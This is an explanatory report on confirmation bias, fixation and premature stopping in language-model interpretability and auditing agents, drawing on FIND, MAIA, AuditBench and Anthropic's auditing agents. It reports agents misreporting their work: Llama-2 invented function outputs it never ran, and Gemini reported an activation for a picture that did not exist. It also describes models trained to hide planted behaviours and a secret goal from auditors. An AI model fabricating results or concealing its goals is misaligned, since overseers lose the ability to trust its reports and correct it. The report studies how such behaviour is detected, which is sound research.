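# Confirmation bias and premature stopping in language-model agents that test hypotheses about neural networks

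## How does a language-model agent test a hypothesis about a network?

Neural networks learn their behaviour from data, so nobody specifies what each part does. Interpretability research tries to work that out after training. Researchers most often study neurons. A neuron takes in numbers from other units and outputs one number, its activation, which measures how strongly it responds to the current input. For example, a neuron in an image classifier might output 9 for a photo of a striped shirt and almost 0 for a photo of a lake. To explain a neuron, a researcher collects its exemplars, the inputs from a large dataset that produce the highest activations, and looks for what they share.

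A neuron that responds to striped shirts might be responding to the stripes or to the shirts, so someone has to test it on a plain shirt and a zebra. Testing a network's many neurons this way is slow, so researchers have begun to use interpretability agents, which are language models that choose and run their own experiments on another network to explain it. The target of the explanation can be a neuron, a circuit (a group of components that together carry out one task) or a whole model. In trials where the researchers already knew the target's true behaviour, some agents settled on an early idea, ran tests that could not refute it and stopped too soon.

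### The loop

In the simplest arrangement, the agent has black-box access: it can feed inputs to the target and read the outputs, but it can't see what happens in between. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a single command that ran a hidden function on any words or numbers the model supplied. In one published run, the function scored words from 0 to 1 by their association with road transport.

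GPT-4 first tested the function on six everyday words. "Car" scored 0.98, while "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree" and "house" scored near zero. In a second batch, "bicycle" scored 0.41 and "airplane" scored near zero, and GPT-4 guessed that the function responded to words for transport. It tried more vehicles, and "bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" near zero. GPT-4 narrowed its guess to ground transport and ran one more batch, in which "motorcycle" scored 0.95 and "scooter" 0.54, while "helicopter", "submarine" and "spaceship" scored near zero. Its final answer was ground transportation vehicles.

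That last batch mixes positive and negative tests, a distinction that much of the later evidence relies on. Motorcycle and scooter were positive tests, inputs that should trigger the target if the current hypothesis is true. Helicopter, submarine and spaceship were negative tests, inputs that should not. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which language models guess hidden rules about numbers, calls positive tests compatible and negative tests incompatible. It treats the current guess as a function r that returns 1 or 0. A test x is positive if r(x) = 1 and negative if r(x) = 0, regardless of what the hidden rule returns. The I:C ratio is the number of negative tests divided by the number of positive ones, so a low ratio means mostly positive testing. For GPT-4's last batch, the ratio is 3/2, or 1.5.

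Whether a test is positive depends on the hypothesis, not on the result. "Train" was a positive test of "transport" even though its result was low, at 0.13. A result that the current hypothesis rules out is a counterexample. The low result for "train" is also hard to reconcile with "ground transportation vehicles", and GPT-4's final answer does not address it.

Later agents have better tools. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) describes MAIA, which runs on the vision-language model GPT-4V and experiments by writing short Python programs. It can fetch the 15 images that activate a neuron most, generate new pictures from a text description, or edit an existing picture. In an example from MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, MAIA tested the hypothesis that a neuron responded to facial expressions,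 chins or neckties. It added a bow tie to a picture of a face, and the neuron's activation rose. Editing one picture is a better-controlled experiment than comparing two unrelated photographs because, if the editor works, only one thing changes.

The cycle has stayed much the same, but designs differ in how many hypotheses the agent must consider at once. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.1 had to write three to five hypotheses in every round. It took 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls on average to explain one component of a circuit, and a run ended when the agent returned a final hypothesis and asked for no more experiments. The agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) works on one hypothesis at a time, but before each experiment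 it has to write which result would support the hypothesis and which would refute it. A refuted hypothesis goes back into the agent's context, and the agent proposes another. In *From Input to Output* (2026), the agent starts with three linked hypotheses about a feature of a language model: what triggers it, how it affects the output and what it is for. After each round, the agent decides which hypotheses to revise and what to test next.

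### Why researchers plant the answer

Real neurons have no known correct explanations to check an agent's answers against, so Haklay and colleagues compared an agent's explanations with ones published by human experts, using six circuit analyses. This worked less well than it first appeared to. Earlier researchers had labelled one component of the small language model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word just before the current one. On 150 fresh examples, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. Claude Opus 4.1 could also list the parts of one famous circuit, and what each does, without running any experiment. A correct answer is not evidence that an agent tested anything if the agent could have recalled it from memory.

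Researchers therefore build targets whose behaviour they have chosen, which gives them a planted ground truth. FIND, a benchmark by Schwettmann and colleagues, contains 1,000 functions on numbers, 1,000 on strings of letters and 275 on words.

The numeric functions include straight lines, sine waves and square roots. Some have added noise, and some are built from two simpler functions. In 15% of them, part of the number line is corrupted, and the function returns noise around its own average there. Finite corrupted stretches are only 5 to 20 units long, while the agent may test any value from -128 to 128. The string functions perform operations such as reversing a word, capitalising it or replacing a letter, and 70% of them chain such operations together.

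The word functions imitate parts of a language model. Of these, 140 respond to one concept, 60 respond to either of two concepts, and 75 apply a factual rule, such as matching a country to its capital. Two thirds of the factual rules fail on some inputs. For example, one version returns "undefined" for every country in South America. Another language model, Vicuna-13B, stands in for the neuron. It is asked to answer 1 if a word is related to the concept and 0 if not, and the activation is the probability it assigns to 1, p₁/(p₀ + p₁). Words that people had listed for a concept had an average activation of 0.85, and words listed for other concepts averaged 0.08.

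The corrupted stretch, the hole and the second concept each let a simple hypothesis fit most of the results while being wrong. Schwettmann and colleagues warn the agents in the prompt for concept functions that the function "may be selective for more than one concept", and they mention in the prompt for numeric functions that some interval may behave differently.

Testing an agent on a function with a known rule helps only if the scoring covers the part of the rule the agent is likely to miss. FIND's main check on a verbal description gives a judge model the description and three examples, one of which comes from the real function, and the judge has to pick the one that fits. When the rule has an exception, only two of the ten such questions test it, so an agent that misses the exception completely can still score eight out of ten. Rott Shaham and colleagues tested for incomplete answers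 more strictly, by pooling test pictures suggested by several labelling methods. If a neuron that responds to trains or dogs was labelled only "trains", the pool could supply a dog picture as a supposedly neutral case, and the neuron's response to it would show that the label was incomplete.

### Dog, car and leash

For MAIA, Rott Shaham and colleagues made 85 planted vision neurons. Each is an object detector given a text description of what to detect, and its activation is the detector's confidence that what was described is in the image. The neurons come in three types, and the discussion below uses one example of each.

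- "Dog" responds to dogs. Neurons of this type are monosemantic, meaning that they respond to one concept.
- "Dog OR car" responds if the picture contains either. If it contains both, the activation is the mean of the two confidences. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.
- "Dog, only if a leash is present" gives the detector's confidence in the dog when there is also a leash, and otherwise does not respond. This is a conditional neuron.

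Trained networks contain neurons as odd as the planted "dog OR car" neuron. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows one that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots. According to *NeuronScope* (2026), many neurons in language models are polysemantic, and a single description of one tends to be vague and to predict its activations poorly. Planted neurons don't cover the full range of real behaviour, however. The detector handles only simple things with names, so nobody can use it to plant a neuron that detects edges, or one that responds to the wheel-and-spoke pattern that flowers share with bicycle wheels. A test on "dog OR car" can therefore expose a flaw in an agent, but an agent that passes may still fail on a real network.

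Suppose the target is "dog OR car" and the agent has seen some exemplars with dogs in them. Four hypotheses that it might reasonably hold make these predictions:

| Test picture | "dog" | "dog OR car" | "dog, only if a leash is present" | "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a leash | high | high | high | high |
| Dog running free | high | high | low | high |
| Parked car, no dog | low | high | low | low |
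| Horse in a field | low | low | low | high |
| Empty beach | low | low | low | low |

Generating a hundred pictures of leashed dogs would not rule out any of the four hypotheses. The most important picture is the car without a dog, because it is the only one here that distinguishes "dog" from "dog OR car". If "dog OR car" is correct, a dog without a car and a car without a dog should both produce high activations. The agent also needs pictures of a horse and a cat to rule out "animal", a lorry and a bicycle to rule out "vehicle", and some pictures with none of these things.

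The agent's main difficulty is thinking to test cars. Exemplars may help, but they are only the top 15 images by activation, and if the detector assigns higher confidence to dogs than to cars, all 15 could show dogs. The agent then has to guess. In FIND, for example, a two-concept function draws on a list of 140 concepts, so an agent that has found one concept has 139 candidates left for the other. If it tries words from 20 of these, it has about a 14% chance of including the right one, ignoring overlaps between concepts. All 20 words are negative tests of the agent's current hypothesis, and it has to spend effort on them with no particular reason to expect a response.

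### Four behaviours, and some failures that resemble them

Four things can go wrong in how the agent conducts this search. On the "dog OR car" neuron they look like this:

- Fixation is keeping an early hypothesis without seriously considering rivals. Every hypothesis after the first is some version of "dog", such as "furry dog" or "dog's face".
- One-sided testing is running positive tests almost exclusively. The agent generates a poodle, a husky and a terrier, and never a picture without a dog.
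- Neglect of counterexamples is passing over a result that the hypothesis rules out. A street with a parked car and no dog gives a high activation, and the agent puts it down to noise.
- Premature stopping is giving a final answer while rival hypotheses still fit all the results. The agent answers "dog" after a dozen dog pictures, with "dog OR car" and "animal" both still standing.

Confirmation bias is the broader term for seeking, reading or weighing evidence in a way that favours the hypothesis already held. An agent can stop prematurely without this bias if it weighs its evidence fairly but has not seen enough. A positive test can refute a hypothesis, as when the target is the leash neuron, the guess is "dog", and the agent tests a dog without a leash. Jhaveri and colleagues mention that positive tests can do this for any hidden rule that is narrower than the current hypothesis.

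An agent can also arrive at "dog" through bad luck, even if its reasoning is sound. FIND's corrupted stretches average 12.5 units out of a range of 256. An agent that tests ten numbers at random will miss a stretch of that length about 61% of the time, and one that tests fifty will miss it about 8% of the time. Schwettmann and colleagues say the agents' failures to find the holes in factual rules were "likely" due to limited sampling, which could mean bad luck, too few tests or a poor choice of tests.

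An agent's tools can also fail. MAIA's original image generator was unreliable when asked to leave something out, such as the flag on a flagpole, and its image editor sometimes failed to remove an object or removed the wrong one. If the agent asks for a car with no dog and the generator includes one anyway, the high activation looks like support for "dog", through little fault of the agent. Code was often the weak point for the agent of Khan and colleagues. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's code executions ran without error, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Llama-2, the weakest model that Schwettmann and colleagues tried, often made up the function's outputs without running it, which is worse than one-sided testing because nothing was tested.

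*AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA-style agent and prompts it to conclude after 25 rounds. If rival hypotheses are still open at that point, the round limit is more likely to be the reason than premature stopping. An agent has stopped prematurely if it answers "dog" in round three, with 22 rounds left, after testing only pictures of dogs.

The final answer is the same word in all these cases, so they can't be distinguished by a score based on final answers. Haklay and colleagues raise this as a general objection to judging interpretability agents by their conclusions. A reader can distinguish the cases from the transcript, which shows whether the agent ran a test that could have counted against "dog" and what it did with the result.

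## What have researchers seen interpretability agents do?

The clearest published example comes from MAIA, the GPT-4V agent that experiments on vision neurons. Rott Shaham and colleagues describe it in an appendix to their 2024 paper, under the heading "Confirmation Bias". MAIA generated an underwater scene that activated the neuron more strongly than any of the exemplars did. It then stopped experimenting and gave a description that fitted that one picture but was too specific for the neuron.

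The high activation was good evidence that something in the picture mattered, but an underwater scene can contain water, the colour blue, dim light and fish. MAIA could have generated a blue wall or a fish on a plate to find out which one mattered. Not doing so was premature stopping. It isn't a clear case of fixation, because the underwater idea came after the exemplars and replaced whatever they had suggested. MIT CSAIL's article on MAIA lists two separate faults: the agent sometimes wrongly confirms its initial hypothesis, and it sometimes draws a conclusion from very little evidence. Despite the heading, the example in the appendix fits the second fault better.

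Rott Shaham and colleagues write that MAIA "sometimes" does this, without giving a rate. They ran MAIA on 100 neurons in each of three trained networks and on the 85 planted neurons, so the underwater scene is one example from several hundred runs. The planted neurons could have supplied a rate, but human judges only chose which of two descriptions better matched the true label. In the first version of the paper, Rott Shaham and colleagues report that the judges preferred MAIA's description in 73% of comparisons with MILAN, an older method that captions exemplars without running experiments. If MAIA answered "dog" for a "dog OR car" neuron and MILAN answered "outdoor scenes", MAIA would win the comparison with an incomplete answer.

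MAIA did run the right kind of test on another task. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a classifier on computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds, in which each breed usually appeared against one type of background. They then asked MAIA which of 50 neurons responded to a breed and not to its background. MAIA often tested all four breeds in different settings, and when the exemplars all had the same background, it checked whether the neuron was responding to the background. It kept 22 neurons. A classifier using only those was right on 83.7% of generated test pictures with changed backgrounds, compared with 73.1% for the original classifier and 70.5% for 22 neurons chosen at random. The prompt for this task stated what would count against a neuron, which may explain why MAIA ran the right kind of test here.

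Weaker models had more basic problems. When Rott Shaham and colleagues replaced GPT-4V with LLaVA-Next or Gemini 1.0 Pro, the agent tended to describe the pictures instead of updating its hypothesis. In one run, Gemini tested a picture of a dog standing on grass but reported an activation of 14.21 for a nonexistent picture of a cat lying on grass.

### Two GPT-4 runs, read closely

Schwettmann and colleagues published two complete GPT-4 transcripts in 2023, one for a word function and one for a numeric function. They present both as examples of structured experimentation, but mention that the numeric answer is not fully accurate. They don't diagnose bias in either run, so the criticisms below are this report's reading of the transcripts.

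In the word run, the planted concept was "road transport" and GPT-4 answered "ground transportation vehicles". GPT-4 tried 25 words in four batches. Its last batch had more negative tests than positive ones, so the problem was its choice of negative tests rather than one-sided testing. Helicopters, submarines and spaceships don't travel on roads or on the ground, so low scores for them fit both answers. To separate the two, GPT-4 needed ground vehicles that don't use roads, such as a locomotive or a metro train, and words connected with roads that aren't vehicles, such as "motorway".

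GPT-4 had already tested one word of this kind, "train", which scored only 0.13. Its final description gave car, bus, motorcycle and scooter as examples of high scores and helicopter, submarine and spaceship as examples of low ones, but left out "train". This looks like a mild case of neglecting a counterexample, because "train" scored about 300 times higher than "boat" and GPT-4 could have taken that as a weak yes. Either way, the result was odd enough to justify testing a second railway word, which GPT-4 didn't do.

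The numeric run contains a much larger error. The hidden function was

f(x) = −4.5 · tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7)) + 5.2.

The function's output is almost exactly 9.7 for low values of x, falls steeply around x = 5.7 and is almost exactly 0.7 after that. GPT-4 searched for the drop sensibly. It tested five values at and around the edges of the range and at zero, then six more in between, and concluded that the output changed somewhere between −50 and 50. It then tested every whole number in that interval, which gave it all the data it needed.

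GPT-4 then reported that the drop lay between −6 and 0. It also wrote code for the function, and the table compares that code's output with the true values.

| x | True output | Output of GPT-4's code |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 9.70 | 7.45 |
| 0 | 9.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 8.05 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 3.81 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Confirmation bias is a poor explanation for this. GPT-4 had no earlier hypothesis that placed the drop below zero, and its previous guess, somewhere between −50 and 50, was correct. It probably misread its results, perhaps by attaching a minus sign to the 6. It also failed to check the answer. It couldn't run its own code, because its prompt allowed it only to call the hidden function, but it could have worked out a single value by hand. Its code gives 0.7 at x = 0, but its first batch contained the true value there, 9.69995.

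FIND's scoring wouldn't catch this mistake. For numeric functions, Schwettmann and colleagues compare the agent's code g with the true function f by the normalised squared error, E[(f − g)²]/E[f²], over the range from −128 to 128, and count anything below 0.1 as a success. The error for the two formulas here is about 0.04, so the run passes, even though GPT-4's code is badly wrong on the roughly 13 units, out of 256, that contain the function's only interesting behaviour.

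### Biased testing or narrow search?

The best GPT-4 agent failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions in the benchmark. Schwettmann and colleagues also counted how many times each agent called the function before answering. Both Llama-2 models averaged 1.4 calls, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.1 and GPT-4 averaged 4.1. One call can test many values, and in the numeric run GPT-4 tested 112 values in three calls. Still, the agents decided when to stop, and their prompts encouraged them to test widely first.

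Schwettmann and colleagues made a comparison that helps to explain the failures. They gave some agents no starting data and others ten exemplars, two related to the function and eight unrelated. A third group got the exemplars but had to answer without running any tests. The scores below are success rates on a three-way choice, so guessing would give about 0.33.

| Model | Target | Own tests only | Exemplars only | Exemplars, then own tests |
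|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Concept | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 | Factual rule | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | Concept | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5 | Factual rule | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Without exemplars, the agents usually began with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids or to *The New York Times*. Starting from exemplars raised GPT-4's success on concepts from 0.56 to 0.89, and Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the agents are "limited by breadth of search". An agent that answers when every word has scored near zero has stopped too soon, but not because of confirmation bias, since it doesn't yet have a hypothesis to be biased towards.

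The jump from 0.56 to 0.89 does not rule out fixation, because exemplars would also help an agent that always kept its first idea by making that idea more often right. On concepts, GPT-4 did no better with exemplars and experiments than with exemplars alone. This could mean that it never changed its first idea, or that its first idea was usually correct. On factual rules, however, running experiments after seeing the exemplars raised GPT-4's score from 0.74 to 0.92, so its tests did improve its answers there.

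Narrow search appeared again in a much larger experiment with newer agents. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours, 14 in all, in 56 language models. Most were things a user might never notice, such as a secret loyalty or a habit of arguing against AI regulation. The researchers then trained the models not to admit to the behaviours when asked. An investigator agent, which they built with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, questioned each model and kept a log of its observations and a list of possible behaviours. They tried 13 sets of tools and ran the agent 16 times for each model and tool set, for a total of 11,648 runs.

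With ordinary conversation as its only tool, the agent found the planted behaviour in about 37% of runs. It did well on behaviours that appear in nearly every reply, such as flattery, but badly on those that need a trigger. For example, one target praised the work of Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally. An agent that never mentions Anthropic sees only normal behaviour from this target, however fairly it weighs the evidence. The most effective tools, which used a second model to write many different prompts for the target, raised the average success rate above 50%. Like FIND's exemplars, these tools give the agent inputs it would not have thought of.

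Narrow search wasn't the only problem, and Sheshadri and colleagues had a good way of showing this. They ran each tool without the agent and asked a judge model whether the output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Some tools passed this check and still did little for the agent. The researchers give three reasons:

- Agents often used a good tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation.
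- Some tools produced misleading signs of bad behaviour, and agents spent time on those.
- Agents sometimes saw the planted behaviour and dismissed it as incidental.

The last of these comes closest to confirmation bias, since the agent had the decisive evidence and gave it too little weight. But an agent can also overlook the right answer without preferring another, because it doesn't recognise what it is looking at. Sheshadri and colleagues don't count how often each problem occurred. Their scoring also makes fixation hard to detect, because the agent may submit up to ten candidate behaviours and succeeds if any one is right, so it can favour a wrong answer and still succeed.

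### Keeping an early hypothesis

The best-known report of fixation is Anthropic's July 2025 summary of three auditing agents. One of them, an investigator agent, can talk to a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Its target was a model that researchers had trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret, a challenge human teams had faced in earlier research. The agent solved it in 13% of runs under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions, and Anthropic reports that it "struggles with fixating on early hypotheses".

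Boyer's (2025) reading-group notes, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, describe the set-up in more detail. The target had 53 biases, such as always preferring recipes with chocolate, and the agent had to trace them to a common cause in the training data. A single run took three to eight hours. In such a task, an early hypothesis can be true without leading to the common cause. For example, an agent that finds the chocolate bias could spend the rest of its run on recipes without asking what that bias has in common with the other 52.

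To address fixation, Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and gave their findings to an outer agent, which raised the success rate from 13% to 42%. According to Boyer, the outer agent started with ten randomly chosen reports. The improvement is weaker evidence of fixation than its size suggests, because any method that works 13% of the time will do better with several attempts. Four independent attempts would include at least one success about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), whatever the reason for the failures. The gain does show that the runs differed, since pooling the reports would have achieved little if every investigator had settled on the same wrong idea.

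The same arithmetic suggests that the outer agent had trouble recognising good answers. If each of ten independent reports had a 13% chance of being right, at least one would be right about 75% of the time, but the outer agent succeeded in only 42% of cases. Reports from similar agents are unlikely to be fully independent, which may also help explain the gap. Still, the gap resembles what Sheshadri and colleagues saw when agents had the right evidence but did not draw the right conclusion.

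Anthropic's summary gives the success rates without the number of runs, so readers can't tell how precise the 13% figure is. If it came from 4 successes in 30 runs, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 30%. The summary also omits the number of runs in which the agent fixated. Anthropic cautions that it developed the agent on the same challenge it used for the test, so the result may not carry over to other models. It also notes that the agent had trouble keeping track of its work over a long investigation. An agent that has lost its notes on the alternatives could look much like one that refuses to consider them.

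In a smaller project, *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne saw similar behaviour on a different kind of target, features of the language model Gemma-2-2B. A feature here is a pattern that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has separated out of the model's activations. Their agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and had a tool for testing hypotheses with four kinds of input: inputs that should activate the feature, inputs that should not, matched pairs that differ in one element, and inputs designed to break the current explanation. Even so, they write that the agent "gets stuck refining bad hypotheses instead of starting over".

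In the one run they describe in detail, the agent began well, with five rounds of tests on four different theories. It then rewrote its explanation 45 times in a row, trying to gain 2% on an automatic score, and ran no further experiments. Measures such as the number of rounds or tool calls would make this agent look thorough, which is a reason to be careful with them.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also saw the opposite of premature stopping. In several runs the agent reached a correct explanation partway through, kept refining it and finished with a worse one. They noticed that early findings became buried as a run grew longer, and that the agent favoured its most recent results when it wrote the final answer. As with MAIA's underwater scene, the agent gave too much weight to a late result rather than fixating on an early idea. Telling the agent to keep going would not help with this kind of failure.

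These targets were real features with no planted ground truth, so "correct" and "bad" are the researchers' own judgements. The automatic score is not a reliable substitute, because it depends on how easily another language model can use an explanation to predict activations. One careful human explanation scored below chance, although it had proved accurate in manual testing.

### Do the agent's own experiments improve its answers?

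If an agent tests its hypotheses badly, its experiments should add little to what it could have concluded from a fixed set of data. In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues compared their Claude Opus 4.1 agent, which designed its own experiments over several rounds, with a one-shot baseline on the six published circuits. For the baseline, they gave the same model prepared results for ten prompts and asked for an explanation straight away.

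The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total and did no better overall than the baseline. Both systems came fairly close to the published explanations, but neither matched them consistently. The comparison has weaknesses that could hide a real benefit from the agent's experiments.

The agent started with much of the information it needed. Before its first experiment, it received results for ten prompts from two of the standard tools, one showing which words a component attends to and the other which words its output favours. The scoring was also coarse, because a judge model, GPT-5, matched each explanation to one of the two to seven human descriptions for that circuit. An agent that refined "attends to names" into something more exact might get the same mark as before.

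In the examples that Haklay and colleagues print, the agent's work looks like reasonable science. One of the circuits handles sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". To check whether a component worked only for giving, the agent tried a sentence in which Sarah and Michael go to the park and Sarah talks to someone. To check whether the component needed human names, it replaced the people with a company and a client. Either test could have refuted a hypothesis that was too narrow or too broad. Haklay and colleagues consider this kind of testing the agent's main advantage over the baseline, although it doesn't count toward their score. They don't report fixation, but they also don't count how often the agent gave up a hypothesis after a bad result, so the only evidence is a few well-chosen examples.

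Memory of published findings makes the comparison even harder. Claude Opus 4.1 knew the Mary-and-John circuit from its training but never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. Most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, and they still contained mistakes. On another circuit, it showed no sign of knowing the published findings but guessed a similar mechanism from the task alone.

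To find out how much the experiments mattered, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before Claude saw them. They shuffled the results of each tool and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

(1 − α) · original result + α · shuffled result.

The results are intact at α = 0 and pure noise at α = 1. For both the agent and the baseline, accuracy hardly changed at moderate noise and fell substantially once α passed 0.7. The fall shows that Claude was using the evidence and not only its memory. The experiment can't show why accuracy hardly changed at moderate noise. Claude may have seen the true pattern through the noise, or it may have relied on memory while the evidence was poor. Relying on memory would be a form of confirmation bias, with Claude treating noisy results as support for an answer it already held.

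Haklay and colleagues also devised a score that needs no human explanations. It applies to attention heads, the circuit components that move information between words. If two heads do the same job, then exchanging their weights should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. A head has one set of weights that determines where it looks (KQ) and another that determines what it copies (OV), so the researchers swap each set separately and define the distance between two heads as

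½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the predictions differ before and after the swap. A good explanation of a circuit should group together heads that are close by this measure. The researchers rate each grouping with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are closer to their own group than to any other.

The agent had no consistent advantage on this score either. Its average was higher than the baseline's on two of the five circuits tested and lower on three, and most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. For the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 Small, the agent averaged 0.03, the baseline −0.08 and the human experts' grouping 0.21. Using this score removes the concern about the judge model, but the score still measures only the end product.

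Parkhamchuk and Payne got a similar result. Their agent scored 81.6% on 27 features, while Delphi, a standard tool that writes an explanation from examples without running experiments, scored 83.8%. On FIND's concept functions, GPT-4 also scored 0.89 with or without its own tests once it had exemplars. The main exception is FIND's factual rules. Many of these rules have special cases, which an agent can look for by choosing its own inputs. Experiments may help most where the starting examples omit something important, and weak scores may hide the benefit elsewhere.

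### Noticed, but not counted

Three research groups have reported that an interpretability agent settled on an idea too readily. Rott Shaham and colleagues saw this in MAIA, Anthropic in its investigator agent, and Parkhamchuk and Payne in their Claude Haiku 4.5 agent. MIT CSAIL's article and Boyer's notes also mention the problem, but they describe MAIA and Anthropic's agent, so they add no independent observations.

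The three groups counted successes, and some of the other researchers counted rounds and tool calls, but none of them reports the share of runs in which an agent ignored a counterexample or answered before ruling out an obvious rival hypothesis. The claim that these agents show confirmation bias therefore rests on what researchers noticed while reading transcripts. They had built the agents, so they were well placed to notice the bias and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. But striking failures are easier to remember than ordinary runs, and a few examples can't show whether the problem affects one run in fifty or one in two.

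The evidence is also getting old. All three reports concern agents built on models from 2025 or earlier, and MAIA's GPT-4V dates from 2023. The two studies from March 2026 measured success but did not count how often agents fixated. Nobody appears to have published such a count for an interpretability agent that runs on a model from later in 2026. Much of the material needed for one is already public. Schwettmann and colleagues released their complete dialogues, Anthropic released some full investigator transcripts, and Sheshadri and colleagues released their agent and all 56 target models.

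## When is it a mistake to test only what the hypothesis predicts?

When an agent's hypothesis is about dogs, testing only dogs is sometimes the best choice. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, blamed the habit of testing only cases that fit the hypothesis for people's failure to guess a hidden rule about numbers. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, replied that this "positive testing" is a general strategy, and often a good one. Whether it can expose a wrong hypothesis depends on how the cases that fit the hypothesis overlap with those that fit the true rule.

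Let H be the set of inputs that should trigger the target if the hypothesis is true, and T the set that actually trigger it. A test fails when its result contradicts the hypothesis. The table shows the five possible cases for the hypothesis "dog".

| Overlap | What the neuron really responds to | Can a positive test fail? | Can a negative test fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is narrower than T | Dog OR car | Never | Yes, on a car |
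| H is wider than T | Dog, only if a leash is present | Yes, on a dog running free | Never |
| H and T partly overlap | Any animal on a leash | Yes, on a dog running free | Yes, on a leashed goat |
| H and T do not overlap | Wolf | Always | Yes, on a wolf |
| H and T are identical | Dog | Never | Never |

An agent that tests only dogs can't distinguish a "dog OR car" neuron from a true "dog" neuron. An agent that avoids dogs can't distinguish the leash neuron from a true "dog" neuron. The wolf case is unlikely when the agent starts from exemplars, because its hypothesis will normally fit at least those. It would arise only if the agent mistook wolves for dogs.

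Klayman and Ha attribute much of the confusion to two meanings of "seeking disconfirmation". It can mean testing inputs that the hypothesis predicts will not trigger the target (negative tests), or testing the inputs most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. For a "dog OR car" neuron, an agent following either meaning would test inputs other than dogs. For the leash neuron, the two meanings conflict because only dogs can prove the hypothesis wrong. The I:C ratio counts negative tests, whether or not they could have proved the hypothesis wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues justify using it on the grounds that their hidden rules are generally broad, but on a leash neuron a high ratio would be a sign of poor testing.

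### How often each kind of test fails

Klayman and Ha describe a hypothesis's errors with two probabilities. A randomly chosen positive test contradicts the hypothesis with probability z⁺ = P(not T | H), and a randomly chosen negative test contradicts it with probability z⁻ = P(T | not H).

These two numbers are linked. Every input that triggers the target either fits the hypothesis or doesn't. Those that fit make up P(H)(1 − z⁺) of all inputs, and those that don't make up (1 − P(H))z⁻, so

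P(T) = P(H)(1 − z⁺) + (1 − P(H))z⁻.

Solving for z⁻ gives

z⁻ = (P(T) − P(H)(1 − z⁺)) / (1 − P(H)).

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images, of which 50 show dogs, 50 show cars and 900 show neither. The hypothesis is that a neuron responds to dogs, so P(H) = 0.05. If the neuron responds to dogs or cars, then P(T) = 0.10. Every dog image activates the neuron, so no positive test can fail. Of the 950 images without dogs, only the 50 with cars activate it, so z⁻ = (0.10 − 0.05)/0.95, or 5.3%. An agent that picks 20 of those 950 at random will miss every car about a third of the time.

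Suppose instead that the neuron fires only for dogs with a leash, and 10 of the 50 dogs have one. P(T) falls to 0.01, and 40 of the 50 positive tests fail, so z⁺ is 80%. The formula gives z⁻ = (0.01 − 0.05 × 0.2)/0.95 = 0.

In this example, random negative tests rarely fail even when they are the only tests that can. Klayman and Ha give a general reason. If the hypothesis is about the right size, so that P(H) and P(T) both equal some p, the formula reduces to

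z⁻ = z⁺ · p/(1 − p).

For any p below one half, positive tests fail more often than negative tests, and at p = 0.05 they fail 19 times as often. For example, if 50 of 1,000 images show dogs and the neuron responds only to 40 leashed dogs and 10 leashed goats, "dog" is wrong about the 10 dogs without leashes and the 10 goats. The agent can find those dogs by searching 50 images, but it has to search the other 950 to find the goats. Klayman and Ha compare the larger search to looking for a needle in a haystack, and they argue that most of what people try to explain is rare. Schizophrenia, for example, affects less than 1% of the population.

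The argument fails when the hypothesis is much too narrow. Wason's hidden rule was "increasing numbers", which covers only about a sixth of all triples. A guess such as "increasing by 2" covers far fewer, all of which fit the rule, so positive tests never disprove it. An agent that has a dataset can check for this problem. If a neuron responds to 10% of images and only 5% contain dogs, then at least 5.3% of the images without dogs must trigger it, whatever the value of z⁺. The agent can calculate this without first guessing that the neuron also responds to cars.

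### Labels that are too specific

Positive tests can never refute an over-specific label, meaning one that is narrower than the truth. If an agent calls a dog neuron a "poodle" neuron, every poodle it tests will produce a high activation. Each further detail, as in "grey poodle on a sofa", removes inputs on which the label could have failed. MAIA's description of its underwater scene was too specific, so testing more scenes that matched the description would not have corrected it.

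Random negative tests do only slightly better. If 5 of the 50 dogs are poodles, 45 of the other 995 images trigger the neuron, a rate of 4.5%. Wason suggests the more efficient test of changing an input that worked just enough to break the hypothesized rule. Replacing the poodle with a labrador would refute "poodle" in one attempt. This works well when the inputs the hypothesis misses resemble the known ones, but getting from a dog to a car would take many small changes.

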